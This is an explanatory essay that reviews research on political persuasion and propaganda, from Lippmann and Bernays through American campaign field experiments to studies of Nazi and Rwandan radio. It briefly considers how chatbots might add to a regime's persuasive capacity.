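# What persuasion and propaganda research predicts about political manipulation with AI

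## What it means to manufacture consent, and how persuasion is measured

To manufacture consent is to win public support for rulers, or at least acquiescence, by shaping what people hear and believe instead of responding to what they want. The main instrument is propaganda, which is organised political communication, true or false, that a state or movement uses to serve its own ends. Posters, newspapers, radio, television and schoolbooks have all carried it. Governments can now also use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and the conversational chatbots built on them.

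Research on how well political persuasion works looks contradictory. In American general elections, campaign calls, visits and advertisements change almost nobody's choice of candidate on average. Radio under Nazi control won votes for the party and increased hatred of Jews. Chatbots shift opinions by several percentage points in controlled experiments (a rise from 40 to 44 percent is 4 points), yet the first long test in everyday life found almost no effect. These findings may all be correct, because the studies come from different political systems, measure different outcomes, and only some of them made sure that people saw the message.

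### The history of the phrase

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, had written propaganda leaflets for the US army in the First World War. Lippmann (1922) wrote in *Public Opinion* that the creation of consent was an old art, which people supposed democracy had killed off but which psychological research and modern communications had improved. He described much of this art as control over facts. France never published its casualty lists during the war. Britain, America and Germany spread out the losses from a big battle over long periods, so that nobody at home formed a single impression of the total. Lippmann thought every leader was "in some degree a propagandist", because an official who decides what to release must have some notion of what he wants the public to know.

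Edward Bernays, who had worked for America's wartime propaganda agency, made a profession of manufacturing consent. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he called the practice "the very essence of the democratic process". He liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory. *Semantic Tyranny* (Jansen, 2013) argues that Bernays turned Lippmann's criticism of the practice into a case for it. The texts mostly support this, though Lippmann was not wholly critical. He also thought that leaders in an emergency usually have to secure unity "without real consent".

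The phrase is best known today from Herman and Chomsky's *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), which applied it to the United States, a country without a censor. They argued that five filters bring news into line with the interests of government and business: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaints against dissenting journalists, and anticommunism. Critics objected that the public often disagreed with the media anyway. In *The Propaganda Model*, Herman (2003) replied that theirs was a model of how media behave, "not of media effects", and that *Pravda* was still propaganda even though many Soviet citizens disbelieved it. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much consent the propaganda produces.

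### The minimal-effects view

The first researchers who tried to measure the effects of persuasion found few. For the *Erie County Study, 1940*, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet had a panel of 600 people in an Ohio county interviewed every month from May to November, during the presidential campaign. Hardly anyone changed sides. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), reports that in this study and its successor, most people ended the campaign more certain of their original views, and those who saw more of the campaign were, if anything, less likely to switch. Many of the Ohio voters attributed their choice to someone they knew.

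Experiments on soldiers gave similar results. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested the US army's "Why We Fight" films by comparing men who had seen them with men who had not. According to a June 1949 summary by the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book on these tests, the films taught the men many facts, changed their opinions less, and had little or no effect on their motivation. However, when the researchers tested the effects of one film again after a long gap, the men remembered fewer of the facts, as expected, but some of the opinion changes had lasted and a few had grown.

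In 1960 Joseph Klapper concluded from the surveys that mass communication was "more likely to reinforce the existing opinions of its audience" than to change them, and "minimal effects" remained the consensus for decades. The political scientist John Zaller explained the small effects differently in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that a message changes the opinions only of people who both receive and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive nearly every message but reject those that clash with their views, while people who ignore politics might accept many messages but hear few of them. When two sides campaign about equally hard, their effects also largely cancel, so a net effect near zero can conceal two sizeable ones. A government that silences its opponents should therefore persuade more people than a candidate who has to compete with them.

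*The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) recounts how two Columbia researchers, Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton, argued in 1948 that media persuasion works when nobody broadcasts the contrary message, when the message builds on attitudes people already hold, or when face-to-face contact backs it up. The American campaigns against racial prejudice that they had been studying mostly lacked all three. A one-party state with a youth league and a party cell in every factory may have all three.

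There are reasons to distrust the tidy history in which naive fear gave way to careful measurement. *Fifteen Pages that Shook the Field* (Pooley, 2006) traces that history to a short account that Lazarsfeld himself wrote with Elihu Katz. The sociologist Todd Gitlin made a more serious complaint in *Media Sociology*. He wrote that Lazarsfeld's school looked for specific, short-term, measurable changes in individuals and concluded from their scarcity that media hardly matter. A seven-month panel study cannot detect what twenty years of state television does to a generation, or which subjects never come up. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Media Effects* makes much the same complaint about current research on online misinformation.

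### What a regime may want

"Consent" can mean several things. A regime may want sincere belief, so that people privately think the leader is competent or the war is just. It may settle for public compliance, where people vote, applaud and keep quiet as required, whatever they think. It may want to mobilise its existing supporters to vote or join a militia. Or it may want to prevent coordinated opposition, which even a government nobody likes can do if its opponents stay confused, distracted or convinced that they are alone.

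Bernays gave his "engineer of consent" similar objectives: strengthen favourable attitudes, get sympathisers to act, convert disbelievers and disrupt hostile points of view. He did not include compliance without belief, perhaps because an American public relations man could not use police to enforce it. Herman, by contrast, argued that the power of American propaganda lay largely in its ability to create the appearance of consent, and enough confusion and apathy to let elite programmes go ahead.

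A study of one aim of propaganda can easily miss the others. A broadcast that converts nobody may still signal to existing supporters that it is time to attack their neighbours. According to the signalling account of propaganda, a regime's absurd praise of itself works by displaying strength, since only a strong state could make everyone sit through it. A survey of beliefs would then show that the propaganda had failed to persuade, even though the regime had got what it wanted. Persuasion may also matter less once a dictator has the other tools of rule. The encyclopedia article *Communication, Mass* reports that wartime and postwar studies of totalitarian states found this.

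### Asking people who are afraid to answer

Sincere belief is the hardest of these to measure, because giving the wrong answer in a dictatorship can be dangerous. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people publicly expressing views they don't privately hold, out of fear or conformity. It distorts surveys and also helps regimes survive, because when all the discontented hide their views, each of them thinks the others are content. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable before 1989 and then fell quickly.

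Researchers use list experiments to try to get around the fear. They randomly split a sample into two groups. People in one group see the names of, say, three historical politicians and say how many of them they support, without saying which. The other group does the same with those three names plus the current leader's. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 1.9, then about 70 percent of people support the leader, and no individual has given an opinion of him.

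The method needs large samples because its estimate is the difference between two noisy averages. Someone who supports none of the four, or all of them, still reveals his view. A longer list may also change how people count. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments on Vladimir Putin in Russia in early 2015 and estimated his support at around 80 percent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. They suspected that the method pushed the figure down slightly. So fear did not account for most of Putin's popularity at that time. A list experiment can't show whether propaganda did, because it measures only how much support exists.

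### Three ways to find a cause

To show that a message caused an opinion, researchers need a comparable group who did not get the message. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, show the message to a random subset, and question everyone. Nearly all participants attend to the message, often because they are paid to, so the design gives a clean estimate of its effect on people who do. It cannot show how many people would attend to the message in everyday life, and it usually measures participants' answers only minutes after they see it.

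A field experiment randomly assigns messages or tools to people in their ordinary lives. In an early example described by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others nothing. Of those given the card, 42 percent registered, compared with 33 percent of the others. The result includes people who threw the card away, so it measures the effect of handing out cards rather than of reading them. Field experiments are hard to run on a dictatorship's broadcasts, because the government is unlikely to let outside researchers randomly choose who hears them.

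To study dictators' broadcasts, researchers mostly depend on natural experiments, which use chance differences in exposure instead of random assignment. For example, a hill may block the radio signal to one village but not the next, so researchers can compare how the two villages voted. These studies measure the effects of real propaganda, sometimes after years of exposure, and the outcomes can include votes and killings. But if the villages behind the hill were also poorer or more religious, researchers have to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the radio. They also can't vary a past broadcast to test which part of the message mattered.

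### The persuasion rate

To compare different studies, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate when the outcome is a yes-or-no act, such as voting. The persuasion rate is the share of people who change their choice because of a message, among those who were exposed to it and were not already convinced.

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

In this formula, y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have done it with no message.

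Suppose a campaign mails reminders to vote to 1,000 people, and turnout among them rises by 1 percentage point, or 10 extra voters. If only 100 of them received the reminder, and 80 of those would have voted anyway, the campaign had 20 people left to persuade. It persuaded 10 of them, a persuasion rate of 50 percent. The persuasion rate measures the effect only among people who received the message and would not otherwise have voted, while the 1-point rise measures the effect across everyone the campaign tried to reach. High persuasion rates in studies of propaganda are therefore compatible with small changes in the vote.

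The rate also depends on assumptions. When researchers do not know how many people received a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group did, which makes the result a lower bound. But *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2023) shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. In the example above, this could happen if the 100 people who got the reminder were less regular voters than the rest. If only 60 of them would have voted anyway, the campaign had 40 people to win over, and the rate falls to 25 percent.

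### From one listener to a population

To get from a persuaded listener to a change in a country, it helps to keep four quantities apart:

total effect = share reached × effect per person reached × share that lasts − effect of opposing messages

Suppose a ministry's broadcasts reach half of all adults and move them by 4 points on average, and half of that change lasts until the election. The average shift across all adults is then 0.5 × 4 × 0.5, or 1 point. If foreign radio and opposition leaflets offset 0.4 of a point, the net effect is 0.6. Suppose the ministry also has a chatbot that moves its users by 10 points, with the same persistence, but only 2 percent of adults consult it about politics. The chatbot is far more persuasive per person, but because it reaches so few people, its effect across all adults before any opposing messages is 0.1 of a point, a tenth of the broadcasts' effect.

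None of the four can safely be guessed from the others. Reach is often poor among the people the persuader most needs to reach. In the late 1930s, Lazarsfeld found that educational radio drew mainly people who were already educated. Persistence varies a great deal. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) finds that support for members of the US Congress rose by 1 point in the week after days when their tweets only assigned blame, and that the gain faded within two weeks. By contrast, some of the opinion changes produced by the army films grew over time. Censorship acts on the last term. A government that jams foreign radio raises its total effect without making its own broadcasts more convincing.

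A new tool meaningfully raises a regime's capacity to manufacture consent if it produces more sincere support or acquiescence than the regime's existing tools could at the same cost and level of coercion. The cost has to be the same because a state that gains a point of public support by spending heavily on chatbots might have gained as much by spending the money on television. The level of coercion has to be the same because people also fall silent when arrests increase. This standard is harder to meet in a state whose television, schools and censors already form a large and practised propaganda apparatus than in a state with a weak one.

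## Campaign contact and advertising in American elections

American campaigns spend billions of dollars trying to change voters' minds. Since the late 1990s, political scientists have convinced some campaigns to run field experiments that measure how many votes this effort wins. It wins close to none in general elections, where a Republican runs against a Democrat.

### Forty-nine field experiments

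The main evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). Kalla and Broockman looked for every study that used random assignment, or a credible substitute for it, to estimate how mail, phone calls, home visits, leaflets or advertisements affected Americans' choice of candidate. They also asked other researchers for unpublished work, because studies that find no effect often go unpublished. They found 40 studies, and in all of them a real campaign had chosen the voters and delivered the message.

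Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and the most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Voters misreporting their choices can't explain why the effect is so small, because the experiments that used actual precinct vote counts found an average effect of −0.02.

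The evidence was weakest on personal contact. Eight earlier sets of results on visits and phone calls showed an average effect of −2 points, with a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. A conversation at the door is the best-known way to raise turnout, so it would probably persuade voters if anything could. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, which is affiliated with the AFL-CIO union federation and sends canvassers to talk to voters at home.

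Working America first invited voters by post to take online surveys on dozens of political and social topics, with no mention of canvassing. Canvassers then visited the people who had responded. Every visit began with the same words, and once the right person had come to the door, the canvasser gave either the political message or an unrelated one. Only people who had come to the door got the follow-up surveys, so the researchers were comparing similar groups, and the many voters who were out did not dilute the result. The design gave them about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier studies together.

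In the political conversations, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. The researchers combined each voter's choice of candidate and ratings of the candidates into a single score, measured in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. In an evenly divided electorate, one SD of vote choice is 50 percentage points, so they counted 0.02 SD as 1 point. The score is probably easier to change than a vote, since people can warm to a candidate they still won't vote for.

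Canvassing hardly changed support for candidates in the 2016 election. In experiments in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri that measured effects within two months of the election, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point against the canvassers' candidate. Adding older studies of personal contact gives an average of 0.58 percentage points in the candidate's favour, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing is not a good explanation for these results, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points.

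### When campaigns did persuade

Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two rare circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and a survey measured the effect soon afterwards. Four experiments followed the same voters until closer to the election, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

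| Election and method | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, later survey | Late contact, late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio senator, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. In the Texas experiment, the gain from advertisements for Governor Rick Perry vanished within a week.

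Kalla and Broockman attribute this to the other information voters receive. Months before an election, few people are thinking about the candidates, so a canvasser who mentions a senator's record on jobs brings up something voters would not otherwise have thought about. By October, the news has covered both candidates at length and most voters have settled on their own party's candidate, so the early message has lost its advantage. A late message also adds little, since voters have already heard most of the arguments and kept the ones they care about.

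This account is plausible, but the four experiments are small. The late effect of mail, for example, has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so it may be no smaller than the early effect. Only the Ohio results show a statistically clear difference between early and late contact. The main evidence that late contact fails is the 0.13 average across the larger set of studies.

The other circumstance combined an unusual candidate with expensive research on whom to contact. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, many of whom did not know that the Republican incumbent disagreed with them. It sent only those voters a mailer about the senator's record, which raised the Democrat's support among them by 3.9 points. Few campaigns can copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few incumbents disagree this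 much with their supporters.

Working America instead used its own early experiments to find persuadable voters. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a brief for practitioners by Kalla and Broockman, reports that this targeting gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. But in their article, the average effect for all the canvassing that used this targeting is just under 1 point and not distinguishable from zero, and they warn that the exceptions could be flukes.

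Campaign contact had larger average effects in contests without party labels. It moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries. The interval for primaries runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero, so that evidence is weaker than the article's wording suggests.

### Advertisements that people certainly saw

Field experiments on television are rare because they are expensive. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, used survey experiments instead. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed 34,000 people either current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. They tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments.

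On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Both effects were measured in people who had just watched the advertisement, so the effect on an election would presumably be smaller.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects conceal large ones under the right conditions, as many researchers had suspected they might. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and candidates' advertisements about as well as those from outside groups. Effects were also similar in battleground and other states, and in the primaries and the general election. Democrats did respond more to pro-Democratic advertisements, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican ones.

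The project also shows how people could come to believe, wrongly, that certain kinds of advertisement are especially persuasive. Most weekly samples had only about 1,000 people, so the results varied by chance from week to week. According to the paper's *Errata*, which changes eight figures but no conclusions, the largest favourable effect was 0.43 of a scale point, for an advertisement called "Example" in the week of 31 October. If the researchers had published only their statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen that result and three large negative ones, and could have invented an explanation for each.

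The claim that effects are "small regardless of context" is still a little too strong for votes. The researchers estimated that the true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of 2 points, almost three times the average effect. If that is right, a fairly good advertisement could gain nearly 3 points among the people who see it. However, the researchers would have needed to test far more advertisements to measure this spread well.

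### How much testing helps

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses every relevant experiment that Swayable, a testing company, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, nobody could have left out the failures.

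The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the advertisements' true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, so an advertisement 50% more effective than average is not unusual.

Nobody seems able to predict which advertisement will work best. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features that scholars or consultants consider important, such as tone, emotion, the messenger and the use of facts. Only one feature predicted success with any consistency from one set of elections to the next: "pushier" advertisements did better in both sets of 2020 races, but only on favourability.

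A campaign can make several advertisements, test them and air the most effective one. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the 2020 presidential race, that would have raised the effect from about 0.85 of a point to 1.2, assuming the test always picked the best advertisement. If AI made advertisements cheap to produce, campaigns could test many more, but the returns diminish quickly. The best of fifty would reach about 1.6 points, if machine-made advertisements varied as much as those from 2020.

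Small gains per viewer can be worth a lot of money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million for advertising. At the usual estimate of $200 per vote, that budget would win 25,000 votes. Spending the best share of it on testing advertisements, somewhere above 10 percent, added about 15,000 votes. A campaign with $1 million gained only about 1,600. They concluded that testing increases the influence of money in elections. The simulation assumes that an advertisement that does twice as well in a survey also does twice as well on television. They acknowledge that nobody has properly tested this assumption.

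### People who did change their minds

Brief contact can still change minds. In an earlier experiment in South Florida, canvassers talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes, asking them to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. The conversations reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months. Attack advertisements lowered support for an anti-discrimination law among all the voters in the study, but those who had talked with the canvassers about transgender people remained more supportive than the rest.

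The later experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested what made such conversations work. In the autumn of 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants. With one group, they made the usual arguments and corrected misconceptions. With a second group, they did the same but also talked about immigrants they knew, asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without judging. A third group had a short conversation on another subject.

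Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories raised support for immigrants by an average of 0.08 SD across surveys spanning about four months. People in the group with stories strongly supported an average of 33 percent of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29 percent in the third group. These effects occurred during the midterm campaign, while President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Two other experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, also found lasting effects of 0.08 SD in person and 0.04 SD by phone.

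The conversations with stories averaged 11 minutes and the others 5, so the extra time could have contributed. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did not work better in their second experiment. Their follow-up, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), separated the kinds of storytelling and found the best evidence for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

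Partisan television has moved votes in general elections too. Fox News began in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared these towns and found that Fox had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points by 2000. This implies that Fox convinced between 3 and 28 percent of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so, depending on how one counts the audience. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu later studied differences in Fox's channel number, since people watch a channel more when its number is convenient. They estimated that watching Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of its channel number.

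Both are natural experiments, and they depend on the towns having followed the same political trends before Fox arrived or moved. Broockman and Kalla later randomised viewing directly. For about a month in autumn 2020, they paid some regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. Most participants were firm conservatives, but at the end of the month those paid to watch CNN were about 5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and their views had shifted on several political topics. Most went back to Fox once the payments stopped, and most of the changes faded within two months.

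The canvassers who reduced prejudice were not asking anyone to abandon a party's candidate. That helps explain their success, but only partly, because arguments alone had no effect on the same issue. Television probably differs mainly in the amount of exposure. A regular Fox viewer may watch for hours every week, for years, while most field experiments measure the effect of one leaflet or one visit. Cable news is also one-sided in what it leaves out. The CNN experiment suggests that many Fox viewers held their views partly because they had not heard certain facts, and that they needed to keep seeing the other side's coverage to maintain their new views.

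### Why campaign effects are small

Inattention is the simplest explanation for the small effects of campaign contact and advertising, but probably not a complete one. People throw leaflets away and leave the room during commercials, which surely reduces the effect of real campaigns. But Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still changed almost no votes. In survey experiments by Coppock and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the people assigned to see a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, and the effects were still small.

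Party loyalty explains more, since contact moves votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label. In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left leaflets about two other races without discussing them, and the effect was clearest for a state Supreme Court seat whose candidates had no party label on the ballot. But if loyalty were the only explanation, independents should be much easier to persuade than partisans. Hewitt and colleagues found them only somewhat easier to persuade, and neither the canvassing studies nor Coppock and colleagues found a reliable difference.

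How much voters already know may matter as much. Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything they have heard, with each item counting equally. A fifth item would make up 20 percent of the new opinion for someone who has heard four, but a hundredth would make up only 1 percent for someone who has heard 99. The second voter is just as open to evidence, but one more message barely changes their opinion.

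Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, compared this explanation with party loyalty in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters knew more about Donald Trump, the sitting president, than about Joe Biden, and messages about Biden changed more votes than messages about Trump. Loyalty alone would not predict that difference, since the same voters were choosing between the same two parties. The Swayable archive fits this pattern, with larger effects in lower-profile races than in the presidential one. The information explanation also accounts for early contact working better than late contact. But it can't be the only explanation, because the immigration canvassers' arguments failed while their stories succeeded.

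Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't directly explain why the field experiments found zero effect. The researchers assigned contact to individual voters or households, and the rival campaign didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't have directed its response only at voters who got the message. The great majority of these voters had received no other persuasive visit, so they weren't already tired of canvassers either.

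Competition may still matter indirectly. Voters in a contested election hear both sides from the news, friends and the campaigns, which may be why each extra message has so little effect. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that tests which isolate one message from these other influences overstate what campaigns achieve. They are probably right about real elections in free countries.

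The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of a whole campaign, because nearly all of them measured one additional contact. Many effects too small to detect could add up. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing this. It studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of anti-Trump advertising on social media in 2020. The advertising did not change average turnout, though it may have slightly raised turnout among Biden's likely supporters relative to Trump's. The experiment could not measure whom people voted for.

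The average effect of zero therefore applies to one more message sent late in a contest between two well-known parties, when voters have already heard from both. Some Americans did change their views of immigrants after an 11-minute conversation, and some changed their votes after Fox News became available in their towns. No American field experiment has tested what happens when one side controls the broadcasts for years and the other has no way to answer.

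## Radio propaganda in Nazi Germany and Rwanda

From 1929, the governments of the Weimar Republic, a democracy founded in 1919, broadcast political programmes and kept the Nazis off the air with few exceptions. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he took control of radio and kept his opponents off it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses this reversal to estimate how much radio affected votes, party membership and the persecution of Jews.

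### Who could hear the radio

Before 1929, German radio offered concerts, plays and lectures, and a regulation banned party politics. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying war reparations. The government campaigned against it on the radio, and afterwards kept broadcasting political news slanted in its favour. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. Radio changed much more abruptly when Hitler took office. He had never spoken on it before, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933.

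District records of radio subscriptions survive for only three dates, so Adena and colleagues calculated how strong the signal was in each of about 950 districts. They used an engineering model based on each transmitter's location, its power and the surrounding terrain. More households paid the monthly fee to listen where the signal was stronger.

Engineers put the transmitters in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so signal strength was not random. The researchers also couldn't rely on hills alone to create chance differences in reception, because much of Germany is flat. They therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest big city, occupations, religion, unemployment and how people had voted in 1924.

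Two checks make the comparison more convincing. Signal strength had no relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The estimated effect of radio also changed from hurting the Nazis in 1930 to helping them in 1933, whichever year's signal map the researchers used. A hidden difference between districts could explain these results only if its own effect reversed in the same way.

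### Votes before and after Hitler took office

The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to about 18 percent in 1930, but it grew less where people could hear the radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 4.1 percentage points more without radio. In March 1933 radio had the opposite effect. The Nazis won 43.9 percent, and their estimated share without radio is 2.9 points lower, a difference of about a quarter of what the party had gained since the November 1932 election.

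The persuasion rate was 36.8 percent for the government's message against extremist parties in 1930, compared with 9.8 percent for the Nazis' message in 1933. Both figures assume that four voters listened for each radio subscription.

The Nazis were not necessarily worse broadcasters, since their campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Persuading people to vote for one party is also harder than persuading them not to vote for another, because they can avoid voting for a party by staying at home.

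The 1933 figure also combines the effects of two changes, because broadcasts hostile to the Nazis stopped just as Nazi broadcasts began. Some of the gain may have come from voters whom the earlier programmes had kept from supporting the Nazis. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 2013 draft of *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, by the same researchers, put the size at 1.2 points instead of 2.9.

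Radio seems to have had a larger effect on Nazi Party membership. In 1932 signal strength had no significant relation to the number of new members, but from February to May 1933 more people joined where the signal was stronger. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 percent of the new members in those months to radio. Some of them may have been convinced Nazis, and others may have learned from the radio that it was now wise to join.

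### Denunciations and antisemitic letters

Once the Nazis had banned all other parties, election results no longer measured support for them. Adena and colleagues instead measured ordinary Germans' actions against Jews, by counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938 and the Jews deported from each city up to 1942. In those years deportations still depended largely on neighbours denouncing people to the police.

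A radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21 percent, from an average of 11.7 people per city, and letters by 22 percent, from an average of 1.76. It had no clear effect on synagogue attacks during the November 1938 pogrom. Party officials organised those attacks, so local opinion may have mattered less.

Towns differed widely around these averages. To find places with a history of antisemitism, the researchers identified towns whose inhabitants had attacked their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, as happened in many parts of Germany. Voigtländer and Voth report in *Hatred transformed* that towns with such pogroms were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s.

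Radio increased deportations and letters about three times as much in towns that had seen a medieval pogrom as it did on average. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent.

Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners in these towns recognised the broadcasts as false and so thought worse of the regime. They may then have been less willing to denounce Jews and more willing to hide them. This is plausible, but the researchers had no direct evidence of what listeners thought.

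The evidence that propaganda backfired is also narrower than the evidence that it worked better on a receptive audience, since the backfire result comes mainly from towns without medieval pogroms. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other measures of how receptive a place was: its vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924, and how unequally its land was distributed in 1895. Radio again had more effect where these were high, but where they were lowest it usually had no effect rather than a negative one.

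Even the better-supported finding implies that the average effect measured in one population may not predict the effect of identical broadcasts in another. It is much easier for a regime to turn existing prejudice into action than to convert people who disagree with it.

### What Nazi schooling left behind

Letters and denunciations show what people did while the regime rewarded antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects that lasted long afterwards. They used the German Social Survey from 1996 and 2006, which included questions about Jews. One question, quoted in their summary, *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain.

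Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews than other generations. The difference was greatest among people from districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Radio propaganda also had more effect where prejudice was already stronger, though these researchers measured earlier prejudice differently and asked about beliefs instead of counting actions.

Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools were probably more effective than radio or cinema. The effect of lessons is difficult to isolate because this generation also grew up with the Hitler Youth, the war and defeat. But the survey answers are hard to explain as obedience, because the regime had been gone for half a century and antisemitism had long since stopped helping people get ahead in Germany.

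### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsi, members of a minority that made up about a tenth of the population. Militias did much of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary civilians also took part. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called on listeners to exterminate the Tutsi.

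Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people the radio station RTLM led to take part in the genocide. RTLM had two transmitters, one on a high mountain and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Rwanda's many hills made reception differ even between neighbouring villages. He used the transmitters' specifications and a detailed terrain map to calculate what share of each village had reception.

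Villages near a transmitter or on high ground might have differed from others in ways that affected the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, and adjusted for each village's distance to the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. Most of the remaining variation in reception came from whether a hill happened to block the signal's path. Villages with better reception did not differ significantly from the others on any characteristic he tested.

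He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in 1,065 villages. Nationwide, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, which at village level usually meant militia violence, and 433,000 for individual violence. Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. Most villages had only partial reception, so a more typical difference in reception, one standard deviation, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions.

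The violence also spread to villages nearby. For each village, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated what share of the people living within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. Where that share was 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, prosecutions for militia violence were 48 percent higher. He found no such effect at greater distances, and none on individual violence. These results fit interviews in which killers described militiamen driving in from the surrounding area to lead the larger attacks.

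Combining these effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10 percent of all participation, or 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share is 29 percent for militia violence and 6.5 percent for individual violence. He estimates that about 22,000 militia members joined because of the station, about 16,000 of them because of reception in neighbouring villages and 6,000 because of reception in their own.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure because some courts may have prosecuted more of the guilty than others. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 and found that more of the respondents' children had died where RTLM reception was better. He also found that reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, had no significant effect on violence, so access to radio in general does not explain the result.

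### Criticism of the Rwandan estimate

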